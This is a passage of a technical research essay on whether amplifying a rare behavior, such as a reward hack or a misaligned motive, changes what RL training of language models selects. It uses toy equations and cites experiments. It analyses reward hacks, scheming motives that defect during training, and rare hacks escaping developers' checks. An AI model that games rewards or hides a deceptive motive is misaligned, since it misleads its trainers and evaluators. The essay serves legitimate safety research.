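These two constants are enough to work out an example, using numbers calculated from the equations rather than taken from either work. Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and start at 6% and 4%, while failure earns 0 and starts at 90%. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so each u can be set to one divided by the starting probability. That gives 16.67 and 25 for the two successful actions and 1.11 for failure. The difference between the first two stays at 8.33, and the product of all three stays at 463. By the time failure has fallen to 1%, the u values for the successful actions are 0.75 and 9.08.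 The first action, which started 1.5 times as likely as the second, is then about 12 times as likely.

| Failure | First action | Second action | Lead of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 1% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 97.2% | 2.7% | 36 to 1 |

The second action succeeds every time the model tries it, yet after an initial rise it becomes less and less likely. Its logit keeps growing, but the first action's logit grows faster, and the gap between them has no upper limit. The logits have a constant sum and the failing action's logit falls without limit, so another logit must rise without limit, and only the first action's can.

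The starting frequency of success also affects how far the lead grows. If the two actions start at 0.6% and 0.4%, the initial lead of 1.5 to 1 reaches about 38 to 1 by the time failure is down to 1%. If they start at 30% and 20%, it reaches only about 5 to 1. Making both actions more common by the same factor therefore leaves more of the minority action in the trained model. Making only the minority action more common can reverse the result. If the first action started at 6% and researchers raised the second from 4% to 9% at the expense of failure, the second would start with the 1.5 to 1 lead and come to dominate instead.

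How much the lead grows depends on how the algorithm measures step size. The natural gradient, a variant of gradient ascent, measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities rather than its parameters. Barzdukas and colleagues note that each logit then moves according to its reward alone, so equally rewarded actions keep their original ratio. The two actions in the example would finish at about 60% and 40%. Optimizers commonly used for language models rescale gradients in other ways, so neither calculation describes them exactly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters less here because it changes how fast the policy moves but not the relative push on the two actions.

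### Chance in the first steps

The equations above use the expected update, but a real run estimates it from a limited number of sampled outputs, so each action's share of the samples replaces its probability in the formula. Geodesic simulated runs that started with two equally good actions at equal probability. The expected update would have kept the probabilities equal, but in the simulations one action became more likely by chance, and further training widened the gap. Runs with identical starts ended with quite different policies, though they differed less when the batches were larger and the steps smaller.

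Rare behavior is especially sensitive to this kind of luck. Suppose two equally rewarded actions each have a probability of 5%. In a batch of 20 outputs, there is a 47% chance that one appears and the other does not, so only one gets direct reinforcement. In a batch of 2,000, each appears about 100 times, and the typical gap between the two counts is about 14. An amplified run may therefore give a more repeatable result than the rare case it represents. If the real behavior arises from a few lucky samples, a range of possible models describes its outcome better than a single model does.

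*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes the same process in diffusion language models, which can produce the same text through many sequences of steps. The reward depends only on the text, so the objective doesn't favor any of these sequences over the others. A sequence that the model happens to sample slightly more often at the start receives more positive updates and becomes more likely, which the paper calls trajectory locking. The paper offers this as an explanation of why training reduces variety in practice, but doesn't claim that the expected update must always have this effect.

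Differences between seeds can be large in real training too. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. Its measure of behavioral dependence ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across the three accuracy runs, so even the sign of the effect depended on the seed. Results varied more between seeds than between the two objectives. Three runs per objective is a small sample, and the result doesn't show that early sampling caused the spread. But with this much variation between seeds, a single amplified run and a single unamplified one could differ for reasons unrelated to frequency.

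### When the more common solution earns less

So far the competing solutions have earned the same reward. Geodesic also considered a case where an honest solution earns 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and a hack earns 1, because it always works. When the two start out equally likely, training moves the model toward the hack, but when the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first.

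The same equations show how long this can last. Suppose honest work starts at 9%, the hack at 1% and failure at 90%. Honest work passes 90% after about 19 units of time, where a unit is 1/η. The hack first rises to about 2%, then declines to about 0.3%, even though its reward is always above average. It overtakes honest work only after about 1,800 units. If both start at 5%, the hack leads from the beginning and passes 90% after about 35 units. Researchers who raised the hack to 5% to study it would therefore see it take over early, while the run they wanted to understand could look honest for about a hundred times as long as honest work took to pass 90%.

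In this toy model, the action with the highest reward always wins eventually, so early frequency can decide the outcome only if the rewards are equal or training stops early enough. Real training often stops long before every small advantage has had time to affect the outcome. In sampled training, a rare hack may also fail to appear for long stretches. But in Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that led to the honest solution under the expected update led to the hack in a few sampled runs, because the model sampled the hack early and training reinforced it.

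The model has only one task and three actions, and Geodesic presents it as an aid to intuition. We don't yet know how long an inferior solution can dominate when there are many more actions, or whether a different policy parameterization would make that dominance permanent. *Physics of RL* adds more tasks and lets skills improve, and in its model the starting frequency of a motive can determine whether that motive prevails.

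### Two motives for the same behavior

Visibly different solutions probably don't often earn exactly the same reward, but different motives may usually do so, because the grader scores only the output. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning leaves motivations more underspecified than anything else.

In its simulation of aligned and misaligned thought patterns, Geodesic gave each pattern its own probability of succeeding at the training task. If the model's weight on pattern i is μᵢ and the average reward earned under that pattern is ρᵢ, the update to the pattern's logit is η · μᵢ · (ρᵢ − R), the same equation as for actions. The example with 6% and 4% therefore also applies to motives. If 6% of the model's attempts start from a misaligned but effective motive, 4% from an aligned one and the rest from an approach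 that fails, training that reduces failure to 1% leaves the misaligned motive about 12 times as common as the aligned one.

This makes amplification harder to interpret. A prompt that invites hacking makes the hack more frequent, but it may also change the mix of motives behind it. The motive "the user asked for this" might go from a small minority of hacks to a large majority. The run would then reinforce a different motive from the one that prevails in unprompted hacking, even though the hacks look the same. Counting hacks can't show how common each motive is relative to the others, which is the frequency that matters here.

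A motive's lead also depends on how reliably it produces the rewarded behavior. Geodesic points out that a scheming motive would sometimes make the model defect during training, so it would earn slightly less reward than an honest one. The honest motive could then gain ground even if it started out much less common. With enough training, even a small difference in reward outweighs the early lead.

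### Selecting among implanted policies

Barzdukas and colleagues proved a general version of the toy result. They considered a model that is a mixture of fixed policies, in which training can change only the weight on each one. Their Proposition 2.1 assumes that the weights follow the expected gradient continuously and that the policies don't all earn the same reward. It has two parts:

- Concentration: the weight on every policy that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.
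- Amplification: if two policies both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps increasing.

They then built language models that behave approximately like such a mixture. In the simplest experiment, every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labeled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with the same questions under both labels. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Afterward, the model answered as each of them about half the time.

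The model then underwent reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, with a reward for correct answers and none for using a particular name. Across five seeds, it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Average accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to zero, because Alice refuses those questions. Training on label B instead led the model to answer as Bob, which raised accuracy under label B and lowered it under label A. In both cases, the model kept the ability to answer questions under the other label but stopped using the policy that answered them. A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 46% to 92% under the trained label and falling from 44% to zero under the other.

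Another version used the language of the model's reasoning instead of the names. One policy reasoned in English and answered under label A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered under label B. After training on label B with a grader that scored only the final answer, the share of reasoning in Chinese rose from 42% to 97% under label B and from 40% to 95% under label A, where the Chinese-reasoning policy refuses.

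These experiments show that reinforcement learning can select a whole policy from those already present, including parts that were never directly rewarded, but they don't show that frequency determines which policy it selects. Alice and Bob were about equally common at the start, the researchers did not vary their shares, and only one of them earned a reward on the training questions. The researchers also implanted the policies by fine-tuning, with clear labels to keep them apart, and a natural mixture of habits may be much harder to separate.

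A further experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues bears more directly on frequency, although they designed it for another purpose. Three policies answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 rewarded the two rarer policies equally, since both answer those questions. The more common of the two ended up with 81% of the outputs, so its lead over the other grew from 3 to 1 in the data to at least 4 to 1. This is consistent with amplification but is weak evidence for it. Training then moved to questions labeled 2026, which only the rarest policy answers. That policy rose to 96% of the outputs, so the more common policy's large lead did not protect it once it earned less reward.

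### Competing solutions in language models

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical solutions from several datasets. Each dataset had a recognizable format, so they could count how often each format appeared before and during reinforcement learning. On grade-school mathematics problems, models with 150 million parameters typically moved almost entirely to one format within the first pass through the data.

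Models did not always end up using the format that was most common at the start. One model began by writing 62% of its solutions in the style of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM, but ended up using TinyGSM's style. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with a similar split but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's style, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. It finished with lower accuracy than the first model. In most runs, the model ended up using the format with the highest initial accuracy. A larger model, with a billion parameters, moved to solutions in ordinary language, which had been its least common format.

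The toy model can explain the first result, in which a better solution overcame a lead of about two to one. The second is harder to explain. With shares of 62% and 28%, and with all other outputs failing, the equation predicts that the more common format will initially gain on its rival only if it is at least 92% as accurate. Accuracy within a format also changes during training, and a format that improves quickly could overtake one that starts out better. Two models with similar starting frequencies reached opposite outcomes, so frequency alone did not determine the outcome.

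Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found a similar narrowing when they trained three existing models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single-answer accuracy on the Minerva benchmark rose from 17% to 24%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 71% to 65%. The problems that improved tended to be those where the original model already gave correct answers a high probability. Where correct answers had been unlikely, training tended to make them even less likely.

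The Qwen model also had two ways of reasoning, with code and in ordinary language, and training gradually eliminated the code. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, but ordinary language had been more accurate on the training problems, so this case fits selection by reward at least as well as selection by frequency. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the narrowing by training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong and adding a penalty for forgetting its earlier solutions. Coverage on Minerva was then 69%. Because they made both changes at once, we can't attribute the improvement to the choice of problems alone.

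A penalty for moving away from the starting model can weaken the feedback loop. Many systems subtract from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current output probabilities have moved from the original ones. For a single choice among actions, the best policy under this penalty keeps equally rewarded actions in their original ratio, so an initial lead of 1.5 to 1 that grew during training would eventually return to 1.5 to 1. When Zhao and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong, the model still preferred one format but kept some solutions in another, and its final accuracy was similar. The penalty also affects any comparison between an amplified run and an ordinary one, because it pulls each run back toward its own starting point, and amplification gives the amplified run a different starting point.

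None of these experiments varied the starting frequency of one solution while holding its reward and everything else fixed. Geodesic Research suggests doing this with a harmless trait, such as calling software bugs "goblins". Researchers would fine-tune models to show the trait in different shares of their attempts, train them on tasks where it doesn't affect the reward, and compare how common it is at the end. Geodesic has also begun testing how well different starting points persist through extended reinforcement learning in large open-weight models. Other experiments address the related question of whether goals learned early in training survive later training.

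### Gradient coupling

In the toy model, actions affect one another only because their probabilities must sum to one. In a neural network they also share weights, so reinforcing one output can raise or lower the probability of another. As in the numerical case, the effect depends on how closely the two outputs' gradients align. If they point in similar directions, rewarding one output also makes the other more likely, regardless of the other's own reward.

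Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, call this gradient coupling and use it to explain why agents keep making certain mistakes, such as repeating an action that has no effect. A common explanation is that a mistake gets credit whenever the attempt succeeds in spite of it. But mistakes also occur in failed attempts, and usually more often. If the model makes a mistake with probability q, and the mistake adds r to the risk of failure, its average contribution to the update is

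−r · q(1 − q).

This is the expected push from the two-action case, with a reward difference of −r. The push is negative, so training should make the mistake less common.

Coupling, in which an update on one action changes the probability of others, can reverse this. The researchers studied ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which successive prompts are nearly identical and the possible actions are few. They updated a model on one prompt and action and measured how the probabilities of others changed. These shifted noticeably, most of all for the same action in a different context. Reinforcing an action where it is right can therefore make it more likely in a similar situation where it is wrong.

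Suppose coupling adds a constant upward push c to the mistake's logit. The correction, r · q(1 − q), strengthens as the mistake becomes more common, until q reaches 50%, and then weakens. If r is 0.2 and c is 0.04, the two forces balance at about 28% and 72%. A mistake that starts at 5% rises to 28%, one that starts at 60% falls to 28%, and one that starts at 80% keeps growing until the model makes it almost every time. The starting frequency therefore determines the direction of training as well as its speed, even though the rewards are not tied. If c is above 0.05, the correction is too weak to stop the mistake from growing at any frequency.

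In practice, the push weakens during training because it comes from good actions whose advantage shrinks as they become reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore expect some mistakes to become more common at first and less common later. They observed roughly this in ALFWorld, but some mistakes remained very consistent, and the share of repeated actions that the model chose in at least half of ten trials rose during training.

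They also found that starting from a better policy helped. On unfamiliar kinds of ALFWorld task, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 48% success with GRPO alone and 85% when it first imitated 300 demonstrations. The demonstrations taught the task as well as making mistakes rarer, so starting below the tipping point can't explain the whole difference. In a more direct test, they trained the model to judge whether actions were good or bad, which pushed its internal representations of the two apart. Success on the unfamiliar tasks rose from 70% to 82% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the extra training signal may have helped in other ways.

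A reward hack earns a high reward by itself, so it doesn't need coupling to be reinforced. Coupling matters more for unrewarded behaviors that resemble the hack, such as editing test files when the edit gains nothing. Ordinary training may suppress such a habit while it is rare, but may no longer be able to correct it if researchers amplify the hack with demonstrations that also make the habit very common.

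## The case that the update depends on the behavior itself

In the policy-gradient formula, an episode changes the weights by η · A · ∇ log π(y | x). This change depends on the current weights, the prompt x, the output y and the advantage A, but not on how often the model produces similar outputs. If two runs match in all four, the episode has the same gradient in both, even if the behavior occurs once in a thousand episodes in one run and in every second episode in the other. The behavior's frequency determines how many such gradients accumulate during training. The strong form of the counterargument is that amplification only speeds up learning.

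Nobody appears to have defended the strong form outright. Osband stated its premise, that the advantage alone determines the weight of a sampled action. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by a company that sells model training, comes closest to its conclusion, claiming that rare hacks are slow to emerge but not impossible.

The premise compares identical episodes in identical models, but amplification makes the models diverge. It raises the average reward, which lowers the advantage of each success, and after a few updates the amplified model's weights differ from those of the unamplified model. The strong form holds only if these differences change the size of later updates but not their direction.

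The direction can differ from the first step if the behavior occurs in several contexts. Osband considers independent contexts with a baseline of zero, where the expected gradient is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

The policy gradient weights each context's log-probability gradient by the probability of the rewarded action, so it favors contexts where the model already succeeds. Supervised training on the right answers would weight every context equally. Suppose a hack has a probability of 0.1% on one kind of task and 0.4% on another. The second kind then gets four times the weight. Making the hack 50 times as likely on both keeps that ratio, but a prompt that raises both probabilities to 50% gives the two kinds equal weight, and the model then learns a different mixture of the two. Making a behavior more frequent therefore preserves the direction of the initial update only if its probability rises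 by about the same factor everywhere.

### How one update changes other outputs

An update on one episode also affects what the model does elsewhere. For a small step, the log-probability of an output y′ on another prompt x′ changes by

η · A · K, where K = ∇ log π(y′ | x′) · ∇ log π(y | x).

K is the overlap between two gradients. The numerical case used this overlap, and gradient coupling depends on it. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel and treat it as a measure of how similar two situations are for the model.

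*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the update token by token. To a first approximation, the change in the model's next-token probabilities in a given context is a sum over every token in the sampled responses. Each term contains the reward, the kernel between the given context and the sampled token's context, and the difference between the sampled token and the model's prediction. If the model gave the sampled token a probability of 10%, that difference is 0.9 for the sampled token and, for every other token, minus that token's probability. A sampled token therefore has a larger effect the less probable it was, and almost none if the model was already sure to produce it. The behavior's rate matters only because the model samples the responses from its current policy, so the rate determines how many terms of the sum contain the behavior.

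The kernel has two parts. The representation part compares the last-layer activations in the two contexts. The gradient part measures whether changes to the earlier layers would move both sets of activations in related ways. Tomihari proves that if the activations never point in opposing directions, the representation part raises the sampled token more than any other token, regardless of context. The activations tended to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.66 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

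The representation part can therefore spread the reinforcement of a token to many contexts from the first rewarded episode, however rare the behavior is. But a behavior involves much more than one token, so a model that becomes slightly more likely to write "assert" everywhere hasn't learned to cheat in all those contexts. The gradient part has to supply the finer distinctions, and Tomihari doesn't measure how widely that part spreads the reinforcement of a whole strategy.

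For whole responses, the evidence is mixed. *TraPO* (2025) assumes that a kernel it defines between question-and-answer pairs is positive when the questions are similar in meaning and the answers are correct. *GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients of different prompts in the same batch and found that 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%) had negative cosine similarity. Unrelated directions are about as likely to have slightly negative similarity as slightly positive, so a share near half could mean that the gradients of most prompts are nearly unrelated. It could also reflect strong agreement between some pairs and strong conflict between others. In either case, the effect of a rewarded hack on other tasks depends on which tasks they are and can't be determined from the hack's rate.

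### When order doesn't matter

Suppose that the gradient φ of each output's log-probability stays as it was at the start of training, and that each episode has a fixed weight a. The total update is then

Δθ = η · (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ).

A sum is the same in any order, so it doesn't matter when the hacks occur or how far apart they are. The same 100 hacks contribute exactly the same total update in a run of 200 episodes as in a run of 100,000. The resulting models still differ, because the first run also trains on 100 ordinary episodes and the second on 99,900. Even under these ideal conditions, a fair comparison must match the number of reinforced hacks and account for the effect of the ordinary training.

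Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, prove a related result for GRPO. They assume that every output earns either 0 or 1 and that gradients barely change during training, a condition known as lazy training. The update is then approximately

√(p / (1 − p)) · v,

where p is the current success rate and v is the average gradient of successful outputs at the start. The success rate affects only the length of the update. The factor in front of v is 0.03 when 0.1% of attempts succeed, 0.1 when 1% do and 1 when half do.

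This is the closest thing to a formal proof that frequency only sets the speed, but it concerns the frequency of success, not that of one particular way of succeeding. If a share h of the successful outputs are hacks at the start and the rest are honest, then

v = h · v(hack) + (1 − h) · v(honest).

Raising h from 1% to 50% changes the training direction from almost entirely honest to an even mixture of honest and hacking. The theorem supports the strong form when hacking is the only way to succeed, but it implies that amplification changes the direction of training when hacks compete with honest solutions. Its guarantee is also loosest for rare successes, because the main term shrinks as p falls but part of the possible error does not.

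Real runs did follow unusually straight paths. In twelve reinforcement-learning setups with models of up to 32 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. The line typically explained 73% to 87% of the variation, compared with 43% in a supervised run. The paths were straight enough that they could predict later weights by extending the lines. By alternating 20 steps of training with 100 steps of extrapolation, they needed only 180 training steps to reach a mathematics score that took ordinary training 1,100 steps.

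The order-independent picture predicts a stable direction, but the researchers' explanation gives frequency a larger role. Every token in an output gets the same credit, so the training signal is very noisy. They argue that the noise drowns out infrequent patterns, so the model moves along the frequent ones. To test the role of noise, they randomly reversed the training signal for some tokens in supervised training. The paths became straighter, and the line then explained 58% of the variation. This supports the link between noise and straight paths, but they didn't follow a particular rare pattern to see whether the model failed to learn it.

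### What makes order matter

In real training, the weights on the episodes aren't fixed. Reinforcing a behavior early produces more occurrences of it than reinforcing it late, because of the feedback loop that Geodesic simulated.

Saturating probabilities have a similar effect even if the researchers choose the episodes in advance. As a behavior becomes more likely, the difference between the sampled output and the model's prediction shrinks, and so does the gradient. Suppose two contexts, A and B, share one feature and each have one of their own. The behavior starts at 50% in both, and the model is rewarded for it five times in A and then five times in B, with a step size and advantage of 1. The weight on A's own feature grows to 1.18, but the weight on B's grows only to 0.70, because the shared feature had already made the behavior likely in B before the first reward there. Reversing the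 order swaps the two weights, whereas with fixed gradients they would be equal in either order.

The features also change during training, and the kernel changes with them. In Tomihari's experiments, the output layer approached its final state faster than any other part of the network. The gradient part of the kernel depends on that layer, so the effect of rewarding the same episode could spread to different contexts at the start of a run than at the end. If amplification moves most of the reinforcement to the start, it may therefore change what the model learns from it. The size of this change depends on how far the features move. Wang and colleagues found straight paths, which suggests that the direction of change is often stable, at least in ordinary training on mathematics and similar tasks.

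### Group normalization

The algorithm also affects how much a rare success counts. If k of the G outputs for a prompt earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, gives each success an advantage of √((G − k)/k). The positive advantages add up to √(k(G − k)). *Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent formula for the absolute values of all G advantages, which add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of successes.

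A group size of 16 is realistic, since *Steering RL Training*, an experiment on reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, used it for coding problems. The numbers for this group size are as follows.

| Successes in 16 attempts | Advantage of each success | Total positive advantage | Total without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
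| 2 | 2.65 | 5.29 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 6.93 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight successes get only about twice as much total reinforcement as one, whereas they would get eight times as much if every success counted the same. A lone success gets nearly four times as much reinforcement as each of the eight, so the update for the same hack depends on how often the other attempts succeed.

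However, normalization has no effect on a group without a success, and most groups have none when success is rare. If a hack is the only way to earn a reward and has a probability of 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 contain it. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. Averaged over all groups, including those without the hack, a hack with a probability of 50% gets about 13 times as much positive advantage as one at 1%. Without division by the standard deviation, the ratio would be about 25, so normalization removes only about half of the disadvantage of being rare at this group size.

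The advantage also depends on how rare reward is, not on how rare the behavior is. If one hack and seven honest solutions succeed in the same group, each has an advantage of 1, even though the hack is rarer. A rare hack gets an advantage of 3.87 only when every other attempt at the prompt fails, which fits the earlier finding that exploits spread on hard problems but not on easy ones.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a single prompt, the expected GRPO update points in the same direction as the ideal gradient and differs only by a factor that depends on the success rate. Normalization therefore affects only the speed of learning when there is one prompt. Across many prompts, it changes how much each one counts, which can change the direction of the combined update.

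Other design choices would give different results. Dai and colleagues divide by the average absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation. In a group of 16, a single success then gets an advantage of 8, while eight successes get 1 each. The total is 8 in both cases, and the number of successes doesn't affect it as long as there is at least one. Many systems also reuse each batch of outputs for several updates and cap the change in each token's probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that more updates per batch can change whether likely or unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. Comparing an amplified run with an ordinary run is therefore not very informative unless both use the same settings.

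### Adam and rare signals

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's size. A weight that gets small gradients can therefore change about as fast as one that gets large gradients.

Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show how Adam helps with rare data. They trained a small GPT-2 model to predict text and grouped the words by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tenth of the data, while Adam made progress on every group. They then created the same imbalance in images of handwritten digits, adding about 10,000 new classes with five examples each to ten classes with about 5,000 each.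 Gradient descent almost stalled on the rare classes, but learned them when run for much longer. The gap between Adam and gradient descent also appeared when every step used the full dataset, so it wasn't caused by small batches missing the rare examples.

The researchers prove this difference for a simple case in which each class has its own input. Under gradient descent, the error on a class with frequency f falls in proportion to 1/(f · t), where t is training time, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same error. Under sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the direction of each weight's gradient, the error falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on f. These results are about how fast a model fits its training data in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, changing the optimizer doesn't help with a behavior that the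 model never samples.

Adam could also change which features are reinforced. Suppose a hack occurs in a fraction q of updates and contributes a gradient of 1 to two weights, one that only the hack uses and one that every episode uses. The other episodes contribute gradients of size 1 to the shared weight, with random signs. Plain gradient descent moves both weights by q per update on average. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its root mean square, which is about 1 for the shared weight and √q for the hack-only weight. The hack-only weight therefore moves 1/√q times as fast as the shared one, which is about 32 times as fast if the hack occurs in one update in a thousand and 1.4 times as fast if it occurs in half of them.

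In this calculation, the rare hack gets most of its credit through its own feature, while the common hack gets about equal credit through both features. The first argument led to the same prediction for different reasons. The calculation assumes that Adam's running averages cover many occurrences of the hack and that no two behaviors share the private weight. Kunstner and colleagues didn't test for this effect. But the calculation contradicts the idea that frequency can affect only the number of identical updates, because Adam scales every update using a history of gradients that reflects how often the behavior occurred.

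### Planted words

Prime Intellect tested how a word's starting frequency affects learning in a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. The company asked the model to write a story about an ancient forest and added a hidden reward for using a particular word. It trained a separate model for each word for 100 steps, with a batch size of 128, and recorded when the word appeared in half of the outputs.

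| Word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach half of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" was close to half by the end. According to Prime Intellect, the rare words followed the same exponential curve as the common ones after a delay, so rarity doesn't make a hack safe. The two-action case predicts this shape if frequency affects only the speed.

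The size of the delay fits the basic equation less well. "Forgotten" started out 25 times as common as "copper", so the equation predicts that it would reach half about 20 times as fast, but it was only four times as fast. Group normalization could account for much of the difference, since dividing by the standard deviation in a very large group would reduce the prediction to about six times. Adam could have a similar effect. The company also concludes that the relationship between frequency and delay flattens below 1%, but its figures mostly show the opposite. Each halving of the frequency added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday".

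The lowest frequencies may also be inaccurate. All six percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would appear in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. If the company used a sample of that size, chance alone could have changed the order of the rarest words.

Although the curves were similar, the models learned different things. The company tracked other words in the stories, and rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine of them by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model seemed to have moved from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week is less out of place. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a copper key or copper-colored leaves fit easily into the stories the model already wrote.

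Both words were rare at the start, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference in side effects. This supports the view that the update depends mainly on the behavior and what accompanies it, so a researcher can't replace a rare behavior with a more convenient one just because the two have similar learning curves. A hack that fits the model's usual way of working might not change its other behavior, but learning one that requires a different approach might reinforce that approach too.

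The experiment can't show whether frequency itself changes the side effects, because Prime Intellect compared different words. It chose them by trial and error to range from close to the topic to far from it, so the more common words also tended to fit the stories better. A cleaner test would raise the starting frequency of "Tuesday" to that of "forgotten" and check whether the stories still turned into adventures. It would also need several runs per word, since the company reports only one result for each and no spread between random seeds. *Steering RL Training* reports high variability for inoculation prompting, one of its countermeasures against hacking, which suggests that single runs can mislead. Prime Intellect also has a commercial interest, since its report promotes the company's hosted training and offers free credits for similar experiments.

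A second set of runs used "silver" as the hidden word throughout and varied the visible task, which required the model to follow up to nine writing rules. "Silver" reached half of outputs in 38 steps when the model earned the visible reward only by following every rule, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for each of seven rules and could steadily increase its reward by improving at the visible task. The speed of learning therefore depended on what else could earn a reward, as expected if the advantage determines the size of the update. The reward from "silver" varied most within groups when the word appeared in 34% to 58% of outputs, close to the 50% at which the two-action formula gives the largest update.

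Prime Intellect also tried changing the prompt. Telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals made "silver" take off at step 41 instead of step 64. Telling it that it could optimize for any scoring pattern moved the takeoff to step 51. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the instruction about metals again sped up the hack, but with the other instruction, the hack didn't take off within 100 steps. The company suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely despite the prohibition. A prompt meant to amplify a hack may thus work through unintended associations or fail to amplify it.

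### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, which the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen proposed for predicting the motivations of AI systems, is the broad view closest to the counterargument. On this view, an AI's decisions come from many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its behavior. A pattern gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. To predict whether that will happen, one works out which actions the pattern would lead to and traces their consequences through a diagram of the training process, from passing the tests to earning reward to having influence on the deployed model.

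In this diagram, a pattern's fitness doesn't depend on how often the behavior occurs. A hack that earns more reward than honest work favors the same patterns whether it is rare or common. An amplified run should therefore select for the same motivations as a run in which the hack arises on its own, but do so faster.

However, selection doesn't favor one motivation over another when both lead to the same rewarded behavior. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the non-profit AI safety organization Redwood Research, attributes which one develops to "implicit priors", meaning everything that makes a motivation more or less likely apart from the behavior it produces. A motivation may be more likely because it was common in the pretraining text, because the network can represent it simply, or because it leads to a decision with less reasoning.

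Mallen compares the outcome of training to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the starting beliefs. Training supplies limited evidence, so the model's starting point still affects the result. Many current models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Seeding changes the starting point. For example, documents that portray hacking as the act of a deceptive AI may make both hacking and a deceptive motive more likely.

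The behavioral selection model also leaves out the order of events, and Mallen considers it somewhat plausible that order matters enough to make the model unhelpful. For example, a grader might catch and penalize an AI's first few attempts at a hack. The AI could then stop trying the hack and never discover a subtler version that would have gone undetected and earned more reward. Making the hack more common at the start could lead to more early penalties, or to an early discovery of the subtler version.

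Developers also exert selection pressure, because they test models before release and change the training when they find a problem. They would probably notice a hack that occurs in half of all episodes and fix the grader, but they could easily miss one that occurs once in a thousand episodes. Whatever motivation produced it would then remain in the released model.

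## Does frequency change how broadly a behavior generalizes?

If training on a rare behavior reinforces narrow features, diluting bad examples with good ones should tie the resulting misbehavior to situations that resemble the bad examples. If frequency only changes the speed of learning, dilution should weaken the misbehavior by about the same factor in all situations. Most tests of dilution concern emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on one narrow kind of misbehavior.

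A learned behavior can extend to more situations or to other behaviors. For example, a model that learned to write insecure code might do so in every kind of program. It might also start giving dangerous advice, but only when a prompt looks like a coding task. Frequency could affect either kind of breadth without affecting the other.

### Diluted data

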